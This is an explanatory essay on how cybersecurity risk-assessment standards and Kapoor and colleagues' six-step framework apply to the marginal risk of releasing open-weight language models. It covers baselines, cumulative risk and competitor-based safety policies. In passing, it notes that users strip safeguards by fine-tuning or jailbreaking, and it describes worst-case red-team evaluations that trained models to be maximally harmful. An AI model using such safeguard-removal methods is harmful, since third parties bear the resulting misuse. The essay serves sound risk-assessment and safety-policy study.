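# Applying cybersecurity risk-assessment frameworks to the marginal risk of open-weight language models

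## Open-weight models and the basic methods of security risk assessment

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight language model because its developer has published its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Publishing weights lets a university inspect a model and lets a hospital run it on its own servers, but it also lets a criminal remove the model's refusals and use it to attack other people's computers. Any estimate of the harm has to be made before release because the developer cannot undo it.

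Security teams have standard methods for estimating risk, and much of the debate over open-weight models borrows from them. The debate is usually about marginal risk, which is the risk with a release minus the risk in a stated comparison case without it. There is no settled procedure for measuring marginal risk or acting on it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI and its regulation in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

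### What sets open-weight models apart

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make the availability of the weights the whole test. A developer can keep the training data and code secret, attach a licence that forbids certain uses, or admit only adults, and the model still counts as open so long as its weights are widely available. They call the two-way split "reductive, but useful", since real releases differ in what the developer shares, with whom and in what stages. It is useful because many of the feared harms arise when the developer gives up exclusive control over how people use the model. They list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

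- Broader access. In effect anyone can obtain the weights, because a developer can hardly enforce limits on who has them, as Meta's release of LLaMA 1 demonstrated in March 2023. Lack of skill or of computing hardware still keeps some people out.
- Customisation. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained in, though a closed model has a similar weakness if its developer offers fine-tuning to customers.
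- Local use. A user can run the model on their own hardware and send no data to the developer, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance.
- No recall. The developer can ask download sites to take the weights down, but existing copies keep working and users can pass them on through peer-to-peer networks.
- No monitoring. By default the developer sees nothing of what people do with the model. Companies that host open models know which ones they serve and could agree to watch for misuse. The developer has no such partner for a copy on a private machine.

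The last two properties matter most to a risk assessor because they remove the chance to correct a mistake. The developer of a closed model can limit misuse with trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, and can tighten these safeguards later. Only the trained refusals remain when the weights are published, and *Beyond the Binary* reports that users can get past built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model complies anyway. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), also reports that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

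### The vocabulary of risk, with a customer database

Suppose a retailer keeps its customers' names, addresses and payment details in a database. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies, contains most of the terms needed to describe what could go wrong. The database is an asset, a term that covers any resource the organisation values, including its reputation. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system. NIST distinguishes the threat source, here an extortion gang, from the threat event, here the gang copying the records. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source could exploit, such as a web server missing the latest security fix.

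Likelihood is the chance that the event happens and does harm within a stated period. Impact is the size of that harm, which can include fraud against customers, fines and lost trade. A control is any measure that changes the risk, such as encrypting the records or requiring staff to give a second proof of identity when they log in. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

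Risk combines likelihood and impact. NIST bases likelihood on two estimates, the chance that someone attempts the attack and the chance that an attempt does harm. In an invented example, the gang has a 30% chance of attacking this year and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does, so the chance of a theft is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. If a theft would cost $2 million, the expected loss for the year is $60,000. A control that halves the success rate would reduce this to a residual expected loss of $30,000.

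NIST allows an organisation, instead of multiplying the two chances, to rate them on a scale and take the higher rating, the lower one, only one of the two, or a weighted average, provided that it states its rule. If an attempt is very likely and success very unlikely, taking the higher rating gives a very high likelihood and taking the lower gives a very low one, so two assessors can agree on every fact about the gang and the server and still disagree about the risk.

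### The steps of an assessment

NIST divides the work into four steps: prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain. To prepare, the retailer settles what decision the assessment is for, what it covers, what it assumes, where the information comes from and how to combine the ratings. The analysis happens in the second step, which has six tasks:

1. Identify the threat sources and, for adversaries, their capability, intent and choice of targets.
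2. Identify the events that those sources could bring about.
3. Identify vulnerabilities, along with conditions that make harm more or less likely. A database with no outside network connection, for example, is harder to rob from a distance.
4. Determine the likelihood that the events cause harm.
5. Determine the impact.
6. Determine the risk from likelihood and impact, and state the uncertainty.

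The retailer then reports the result to decision-makers and updates it as threats and systems change. NIST cautions that assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and it gives organisations wide latitude in estimating the hardest input, the likelihood of an attack. For skilled and persistent attackers, an organisation may assume that an attack is certain to come eventually, or that an attack nobody has yet observed is unlikely. Both assumptions also appear in arguments about AI.

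The international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), covers any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. It is intended as guidance, not as a basis for certification. Its definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is wider than NIST's and includes outcomes better than expected. An organisation begins by setting the scope, the context and its criteria, including how much risk it is willing to take. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, and evaluates them against the criteria. It can then treat a risk by avoiding the activity, removing the source, changing the likelihood or consequences, sharing the risk through insurance, knowingly keeping it, or taking on more of it to pursue an opportunity. The organisation consults, reviews and keeps records throughout.

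ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), adapts the same process to information security. It adds two decision points. The organisation repeats the assessment if it knows too little to act, and may repeat it if treatment leaves too much residual risk. The standard also defines a risk owner as the person or body with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. The 2022 edition contrasts two ways of finding risks. In an asset-based search, the assessor goes through the retailer's servers and records and considers what could happen to each. An event-based search starts at a higher level. The assessor builds strategic scenarios from the sources of risk and their effects on interested parties, according to *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, a guide from the certification body PECB.

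Analysts use other security tools for narrower questions within these steps. Threat modelling helps them work out who might attack, what the attackers want and how they could succeed. Catalogues of attack steps, such as the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification to which NIST refers its readers, list techniques attackers can use. Quantitative loss models estimate how much loss to expect over a period, and severity scores help analysts decide which vulnerabilities to address first.

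### The same method applied to a weight release

We can replace the retailer in this example with a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The model is good at finding software flaws.

| Term | Retailer protecting a database | Developer publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Its own customer records | Other people's records, networks and equipment |
| Threat | A gang that steals the records | Anyone who obtains the model and uses it to attack |
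| Vulnerability | A server that the retailer can fix | Flaws in software that the developer does not run |
| Likelihood | Chance of a theft this year | Chance of attacks on all targets, for as long as copies circulate |
| Impact | Losses to the retailer and its customers | Losses to third parties, mostly strangers |
| Control | Security fixes, encryption, login checks | Trained refusals, then other people's defences |
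| Residual risk | The retailer accepts it | Third parties bear it, whether or not they accept it |

The developer of an open-weight model owns almost none of the assets at stake, and can neither list them nor install fixes on them. Without that list, an assessor cannot begin an asset-based search. An event-based search still works, because the assessor can start from a scenario, such as a gang using the model to break into hospital networks, and identify the steps it would require.

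A deeper problem is that the harm falls on third parties, and the wording of the standards makes this worse. ISO 31000 concerns risk "faced by organizations", and ISO/IEC describes information security risk in terms of harm to an organisation. NIST also counts harm to individuals, other organisations and the country, as well as threats that pass through one organisation to reach another. Yet the last of its six tasks is to determine "the risk to the organization". A developer could follow these texts in good faith, find that a release exposes it to bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, and rate the risk as low even though third parties could suffer serious harm. ISO's risk-management committee lists a group on societal risk management, and ISO is developing a third edition of ISO 31000, so the gap may narrow.

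Even a careful assessment of one organisation is a poor proxy for society's risk. NIST describes threat shifting, in which attackers who meet a strong defence change their timing, method or target. If the retailer's encryption sends the gang to a smaller shop, it lowers the retailer's risk without necessarily lowering society's. NIST also warns that several moderate harms arriving together can amount to a higher level of risk, although the impact of a single event normally limits its risk rating. This is relevant to a published model because it can play a part in many attacks at the same time.

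A model is also a tool rather than a flaw, so it has no obvious place in this vocabulary. It is not a vulnerability, because fixing it would protect nobody's server, and severity scores don't apply to it. In NIST's scheme, a model affects risk by changing the capability of the threat source. NIST reasons that adversaries do not attempt attacks they know are beyond them, so a model that supplies missing skill can raise both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success. In the invented example, if the gang's chance of attacking rose from 30% to 40% and its success rate from 10% to 15%, the chance of a theft would double from 3% to 6%. But the retailer's own staff can download the same model and find the weak server before the gang does. Whether the model raises or lowers risk overall is an empirical question, and the assessor has to examine how it helps both attackers and defenders.

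The method is also harder to apply after release. A developer can avoid the risk by keeping the weights private, but once it publishes them it cannot remove the source of the risk. Updating the assessment can then warn defenders or inform the next release, but it cannot change the current one. Nobody quite fits the description of a risk owner either, because the developer may be accountable but has lost the authority to act, and each database owner has authority only over its own systems. ISO/IEC 27005, which covers information security risk, omits the option of taking a risk to pursue an opportunity, yet a developer does this when it publishes weights to speed up research or win users. ISO 31000, the general standard, includes that option, so it is the better starting point for the release decision, even though ISO/IEC 27005 is closer to the technical subject.

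### Risk compared with what?

The retailer can act on its total risk because encryption protects its records against both old and new methods of attack. The developer's decision whether to release the weights affects only part of the total. Criminal gangs stole data before language models existed and would continue to do so if the weights stayed private. Assessing the release by absolute risk, the total risk once the model is available, attributes those thefts to the release as well.

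A 2023 dispute over open models and biological weapons drew attention to this problem. As Kapoor and colleagues recount it, Gopal and colleagues showed that open language models can generate accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, while Guha and colleagues pointed out that the same information was already on the public internet. Both claims can be true, and neither by itself settles whether releasing a model makes an attack more likely. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. The two studies' results apply to the models of that time, and the comparison needs to be repeated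 for stronger models.

The comparison case is the baseline, and the definition of marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor expects 100 serious database thefts a year if the developer publishes the weights, 90 if attackers have only the open-weight models already in circulation, and 60 if they have only web search. The release adds 10 thefts a year compared with existing open-weight models and 40 compared with web search. An assessor who reports 100 is giving the total number of thefts rather than the number the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework around this subtraction, based on threat modelling in computer security.

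## The six-step framework for marginal risk

Threat modelling is most useful when a team does it before a system is in use. OWASP, a community organisation that publishes software security guidance, organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail or be attacked, how to respond, and whether the analysis was good enough. A team building a payment app would draw a diagram of the app, list the ways someone could steal through it, choose a response to each, and check the result.

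Kapoor and colleagues apply this practice to society instead of an app. Society already has criminals and defences against them, and the assessor has to work out how much worse publishing a model's weights makes one particular kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues divide this work into six steps. They credit threat modelling as a whole and do not trace each step to a source, but every step has a near equivalent in ordinary security practice.

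| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Nearest threat-modelling practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | A type of misuse, the likely attackers, their resources and their method | A threat specific enough to test | Listing what can go wrong |
| 2. Existing risk | Evidence of the same misuse without open models | The level of harm to subtract | Describing the system before changing it |
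| 3. Existing defences | Technical and legal protections, and how well they work | The part of the threat that society can already handle | Listing safeguards and gaps |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | The results so far, plus evidence of what open models add | The added risk if defences stay as they are | Reviewing security when a system changes |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risk | Defences that people could build or improve | The added risk likely to persist | Choosing countermeasures |
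| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Beliefs about models, attackers and defenders | Conditions that would change the verdict | Recording assumptions for later challenge |

### The steps applied to scam emails

In spear phishing, for example, a scammer uses personal details to write a believable message to a chosen person. The assessor has to say who the scammers are and how they would use the model, because a claim like "AI will help scammers" is too vague to test. The scammers might be people with little skill who plan a campaign and have the model write the messages. A government agency with its own writers would work differently and might gain less, so it needs a separate assessment.

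The assessor then establishes how many such scams already succeed and what they cost the victims. Next, the assessor lists the existing defences, such as fraud laws and the filters in email services and operating systems, and judges how well they work. A filter that misses most scams is little better than no filter, and the World Wide Web Consortium's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), written for people who write web standards, counts the absence of an appropriate safeguard as a threat in its own right.

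The assessor can estimate the marginal risk only after the earlier steps. If filters catch an email equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, a model that writes a thousand of them adds less harm than one might expect from the volume. The baseline can be older technology, a closed release or something hypothetical. An assessor who compares an open release with a closed one has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work rather than assume that they do. They may work badly against spear phishing, because a scam email can read exactly like marketing and the malicious part is often a link or an attachment that the model never sees. But the company that runs a closed model can see an account's whole request history and might notice a campaign that no single email would reveal.

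The estimate so far assumes that defenders don't adapt, so in the fifth step the assessor considers how they could respond, including by using open models. Kapoor and colleagues mention better detectors for disinformation and better fuzzers, which are programs that feed software malformed input to expose its flaws. In the last step, the assessor writes down what the estimate depends on, such as how capable models will become, how cheap they will be to run and how fast scammers will adapt.

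The framework has no step that matches OWASP's fourth question, "did we do a good job?" An assessor records assumptions at the end, but no one is assigned to revisit them after the release. OWASP recommends reconsidering a threat model whenever the system changes and after a security incident. Assessments of model weights need to be revisited in the same way, because both models and attackers change quickly.

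### Seven earlier studies, six of them incomplete

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2023) described the evidence on marginal risk as "quite limited". The 2024 paper shows where the gaps were. It scores one earlier study of each of seven types of misuse on the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step in full.

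| Misuse | What the study provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | A clear threat from low-skilled scammers | Whether the emails get past existing filters |
| Malware | Some examples of defences, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Specific attackers, current harm, and a comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Evidence that models make propaganda cheaper to write | The cost of distributing it, and whether it works |
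| Biological weapons | A clear threat from untrained people making pandemic pathogens | What such people could do without a model, and the effect of controls on raw materials |
| Voice-cloning scams | Clear attackers and stated assumptions | How well defences work, and more than minimal comparison with closed models |
| Altered intimate images | Evidence that open models drove the growth of services that make them | Existing defences, and a comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
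| Child sexual abuse material | All six steps | Nothing |

The gaps help explain why people argued past each other. Musser's disinformation study, for example, measured how much language models cut the cost of producing content. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a propagandist must also maintain fake accounts and avoid moderators, which probably costs much more than the writing. People who look only at the price of text may therefore see a much larger change than people who look at the whole operation.

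Thiel and colleagues found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied. Despite this small share, they investigated further and showed that most of these images came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, and that users had disabled its watermarking. They also explained how a surge of realistic fakes would burden the moderators and police who look for real victims. Consistent with this concern, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

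Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the six studies with incomplete scores are not enough on their own to demonstrate an increase in risk from open models. This does not mean that the studies are wrong or that the risk is low. The review covers only one study per type of misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues chose the studies themselves and scored them against a standard that the earlier researchers had not set out to meet. "Six out of seven" is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the whole literature falls short, though the specific omissions are easy to verify. These omissions also seem to have persisted since the review. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

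### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues also carried out two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws in other software) and considerable for digitally altered intimate images of people who have not consented to them.

In both cases, the harm is older than open models and the perpetrators already had tools. Hackers have long used fuzzers and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether a system can withstand attack. People who wanted fake sexual images had Photoshop and later face-swapping programs, and users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram generated more than 100,000 such images of women. If anything, the existing situation looks worse for software, since an attacker needs only one working flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.

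The cases differ at the third step, which considers existing defences. A company can run a vulnerability detector on its own code and fix the flaws it finds before an attacker exploits them. It can also pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer its defences so that one mistake does not expose everything. Running an image generator does not help people protect their own photographs. The main defence is to remove generated images after someone has posted them, which depends on the platforms where they appear.

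The evidence of marginal risk differs even more. For images, it included a large volume of material from the previous two years and several documented incidents. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, then share the fine-tuned model for people with no expertise to use. Developers of closed image generators could enforce limits on such requests, but users of open ones could easily bypass them.

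For vulnerability detection, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. Closed models also offered limited protection, because security teams routinely look for flaws and the developer would have to distinguish them from malicious users. The authors gave code with a publicly known flaw to ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open-weight model, and both found the flaw. One test on a publicly known flaw is weak evidence of how useful either model would be in a real attack, but it shows that the closed system would answer the question.

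At the fifth step, defenders of software again have the advantage. They could use language models to extend fuzzing to more code, explain what a suspicious file does, and watch running systems for signs of attack. They also have better access to the systems they protect than outsiders do. The available responses to images were weaker. Image generators could already run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop their spread. Authorities and platforms could still act against models tailored to produce such images, and against the images themselves, but perpetrators could move to small, anonymous or encrypted services.

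The low verdict on vulnerability detection is less secure than the considerable verdict on images. The authors had documented harm in the image case. In the software case they had an absence of reported harm, and an absence of reports is weak evidence when nobody monitors what people do with a model on a private machine. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the argument that defenders will benefit more, which in turn depends on three assumptions:

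- Defenders will continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools, including tools built on open models.
- Defenders will invest in these tools and change their security practices to make use of them.
- The balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve.

Publishing weights does not by itself give defenders better access, since an attacker can download the same file. Defenders' advantage has to come from something else, such as knowledge of their own networks or early access to stronger closed models. A stable balance of power between attackers and defenders is also a strong assumption. The same paper warns elsewhere that this balance "can be unstable" because capabilities are changing so rapidly.

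The verdict dates from February 2024 and applies to the models of that time. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong cyber capabilities released in 2026, is a much harder test of its assumptions. The verdict is also limited to part of cyber risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that malware creation needs a separate analysis, and they criticise lumping different cyber threats together. Citing the paper as a finding that open models pose little cyber risk therefore omits both its date and its scope.

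### Who has to produce the evidence?

The usual complaint about marginal risk is that it puts the whole burden of proof on the cautious side. Someone who objects to a release may have to complete all six steps before anyone listens, even though the developer can publish the weights without completing any.

The steps do not require this arrangement. An assessor could instead ask the developer to show that the marginal risk is low. The policy recommendations in the same paper do lean towards openness, however. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that governments consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty and "if the marginal risks are shown to be significant enough". They also want sufficient justification before governments place heavy compliance burdens on open developers. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors,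 similarly holds that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence of risk that meets a high standard. An AI Frontiers commentary, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), goes further, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, though they address AI policy in general rather than the six-step framework. They argue that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms have no record to study. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

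Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose separating substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how a developer does it, for example by requiring a risk assessment or a report of serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

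This distinction removes a good part of the disagreement. Requiring developers to complete and publish a six-step assessment before release would be a process rule, and it would put the first burden on those who know the model best. Even the AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision. The remaining dispute is over cases where everyone has done the work and the evidence is still thin. The permanence of a release matters here, because a developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it a year later, with a year's benefits lost, but one who wrongly publishes it cannot take it back. Uncertain risk doesn't justify blocking every release, but "no evidence of marginal risk" should carry less weight when the possible harm is severe and nobody has looked very hard for evidence.

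The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to comparing a release's risk with a baseline at all. In its analogy, a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and finding that another laboratory is equally careless would not excuse it. The analogy works well when the baseline is other developers' risky releases. It is weaker when the baseline is Photoshop or web search, because the comparison then only separates the harm a release causes from harm that would happen anyway.

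Some of the hostility also comes from the word "marginal", which often means "small" in everyday English. Some readers have thought Kapoor and colleagues were calling the risks of open models minor. They mean additional risk, which can be large, and they judged the marginal risk for intimate images to be considerable.

### Limits that the authors state

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete procedure for deciding whether to release a model. It includes no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, or to count what society loses if the developer keeps the weights private. A finding of considerable or low marginal risk therefore does not by itself determine whether the developer should release the model.

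The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse. An assessor has to name a threat in the first step, so the analysis leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of. The paper excludes scenarios in which an AI system takes control from people as speculative.

Finally, an assessor may find a good defence that no single organisation can put in place. To reduce the supply of altered intimate images, a model's developer would need to work with social media companies and sites such as CivitAI, where users share customised image models. The framework can show that these organisations need to work together, but it gives them no reason to do so.

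The framework also does not define how much marginal risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the growing use of marginal risk in AI with the practice of most mature safety-critical industries, which compare risk, both before and after controls, with acceptance criteria set in advance. "Low" and "considerable" are judgements not based on such criteria, so two assessors who agree on all six steps could still disagree about which word to use.

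## Choosing what a release is compared with

Kapoor and colleagues let the assessor choose the baseline, and that choice can change the estimated marginal risk more than any test of the model can. To quantify marginal risk, the assessor subtracts the expected harm in the baseline from the expected harm with the release. Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, for one kind of misuse over a stated period.

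Suppose, using invented figures, that one type of cyberattack would cause 100 units of harm a year without any language models, 130 with the open-weight models already available, and 150 after a developer releases a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 50 units compared with a world without language models, but 20 compared with the current world. Withholding it would prevent at most 20 units of harm a year, because the other 30 come from models people have already downloaded.

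### Five baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | How much have language models as a whole changed the danger? | It counts harm from earlier models against the new one |
| Web search and ordinary tools | Does the model help an attacker more than a search engine and free hacking tools do? | It ignores other models that the attacker could use |
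| Existing open-weight models | What does the release add to what anyone can already download? | It rises with every release, which hides gradual growth |
| Closed models with their actual safeguards | What does the release add to what attackers can get from commercial services? | The answer depends on how well the safeguards work |
| The same model, offered only through an interface | What does publishing the weights add to selling access? | Nobody can observe the alternative |

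A baseline without any models suits questions about the technology as a whole. For example, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines marginal risk as new or amplified threats "beyond traditional attack methods", and examines where AI helps at each step of an attack. This is useful to a government planning its defences, but much less useful to a developer with one model to release, because most of the change in risk may have come from other developers' models.

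Search engines now display answers written by language models, so an assessor who uses web search as the baseline has to specify whether the hypothetical attacker can read those answers. Otherwise, a baseline meant to exclude AI includes some of it.

When the baseline is existing open-weight models, the assessor should prepare them in the same way as the model being released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for these rivals by not giving them the same training. This error is on the cautious side, because a baseline that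 is too low makes the marginal risk look too large. A developer would underestimate the marginal risk if it tested its own model with refusals intact against rivals without them.

Comparing a release with a closed model requires an estimate of what an attacker can get from the closed model. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, as an upper bound on what someone could extract by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. An upper bound on the baseline gives a lower bound on the marginal risk, so if o3's safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

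The same issue affects the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which bases the amount of pre-release evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models well below that level get only light checks. This is reasonable if attackers can use the closed models freely, but if monitoring and account bans keep them out, a much weaker open-weight model may still be the best one available to them.

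The last baseline isolates the effect of openness. In the invented example, suppose the developer could sell access to the new model instead of publishing it. Publishing the weights would add 18 to annual harm if good safeguards on the paid service kept harm to 132, but only 5 if poor safeguards let it reach 145.

The best baseline for a release decision is whatever the developer would otherwise do. A company that already runs a commercial service should compare publishing the weights with selling access, and a university group that can't run such a service should compare publishing with the models already available. Regulators may need a different baseline if they are asking, for example, how far total risk has risen since a given year.

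Partly for this reason, developers have not settled on a common baseline, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

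*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls assessing marginal risk "complex in practice", because a model's effect on harm after release is hard to estimate and depends on context. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) concludes from that report that comparisons need shared baselines, which are "often difficult to establish". Nobody can impose a shared baseline either. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for pre-release checks of a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. An assessor can reduce the problem by publishing the expected harm for each case being compared, so that readers can calculate the differences they care about.

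### If someone else would release an equivalent model

A baseline also has to cover the future, because the world would keep changing without the release. If another developer published an equivalent open-weight model six months later, the futures with and without the release would differ for only half a year. At a rate of 20 units a year, the release would add about 10 units in total. If no equivalent ever appeared, it would add 20 units every year, or 100 over five years.

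Most of the difference between 10 and 100 comes from a guess about another company's plans, so assessors should examine that guess as carefully as the capability tests and consider a range of dates. If the assessor thinks an equivalent is equally likely to arrive after six months or after five years, the expected addition is half of 10 plus half of 100, or 55. Using only the early date would understate the expected harm by more than 80%.

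The replacement argument is sound when the other model already exists, matches the new one at the dangerous task, and is about to become public. It is weaker when it relies on more general evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, but an average lag on general tests does not show that anyone will publish an equally good hacking model by a given date.

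The other developer's decision must also be independent of this one. Developers learn from each other's published models, so an early release may bring the next one forward. In the worst case, two companies each publish because they expect the other to. Each can then say that its release added almost no risk, even though neither model would be public if both had held back.

If defenders know that a model is coming and can use a six-month delay to fix software before attackers have the model, the later release would do less harm than the earlier one, and the delay would prevent more than 10 units of harm.

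Even a model that is already available may not be a full replacement. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. The same conditions apply to a release:

- Attackers know about the other model. They may instead use a famous model that is less capable, or not realise that any model could help them.
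- Attackers can switch to it easily. Moving from a closed service to an open-weight model, for instance, may take hardware and skill that they lack.
- Attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. Models with different strengths can sometimes achieve more in combination than either could alone.

Williams and colleagues rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

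There is also a moral objection that remains even when the forecast is right. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* describes three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2%. With only two developers, it would be 96%. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore 3.2 percentage points, even though each is taking an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

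Marginal risk is a good measure of what one decision will change, but a poor measure of responsibility when several parties are doing the same dangerous thing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Every mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold each of them liable.

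### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises risk by no more than 10% over the current level. If ten models are released in turn, and each raises risk by 5% over the level left by the one before, all ten pass. Together they raise risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though the rule seemed to limit the increase to 10%.

Comparing each release with existing models can hide a rise in absolute risk, because every earlier release becomes part of the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, with absolute risk rising undetected across the industry. Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning, and so do Wallace and colleagues, even though OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was partly based on its small margin over existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say developers should also consider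 absolute risk, since a series of open-weight releases could reach the levels that OpenAI classes as high or critical without any single clear jump.

One remedy is to fix the reference date. If the 10% limit applied to the level before the first release, the second model would fail, because two increases of 5% make 10.25%. But once ten such models are in circulation, an eleventh that adds nothing to them would still show a 63% increase over the reference date. It would therefore fail the limit, even though blocking it would prevent no harm.

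A cumulative limit caps the total increase in risk across releases. With a limit of 25% above the starting level, the first four models would pass, but the fifth would take the total to about 28%. Someone has to track that total across companies. If ten companies each publish one of the models and count only their own, every company reports 5% and none reaches its limit. If they share a single limit, the earliest releases use it up, regardless of their benefits.

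An absolute ceiling avoids arguments about reference dates. If total risk starts at 100, a ceiling of 150 would rule out the ninth model regardless of who had published the first eight. But the total is hard to measure. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so comparisons are often possible when absolute probabilities are not. Developers therefore tend to set ceilings on what a model can do instead of on harm. A capability ceiling is easier to test, but the harm it corresponds to changes as defences improve or fall behind. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* combines red lines of this kind with a periodic review of whether cumulative trends have shifted the right threshold for release.

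European transport regulation has a principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. GAMAB also compares a new system with what already exists, but it allows no increase in risk, so risk does not accumulate in the same way. A new train also often replaces an old one, while old model weights stay in circulation beside the new ones.

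The comparison with existing models is still the best guide to what refusing one release would achieve, and none of the three remedies replaces it. An assessor needs that comparison to decide on a single release, and a fixed reference or ceiling to see the cumulative effect of many such decisions.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several large developers' safety policies include comparisons with other companies' models. Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen policies public in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly.

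| Developer and date of policy | What the policy said at that date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. |
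| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might adjust security levels for a model not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model was critical only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considered what a model added to available tools and information, including open-weight models. |
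| Amazon, February 2025 | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search. |

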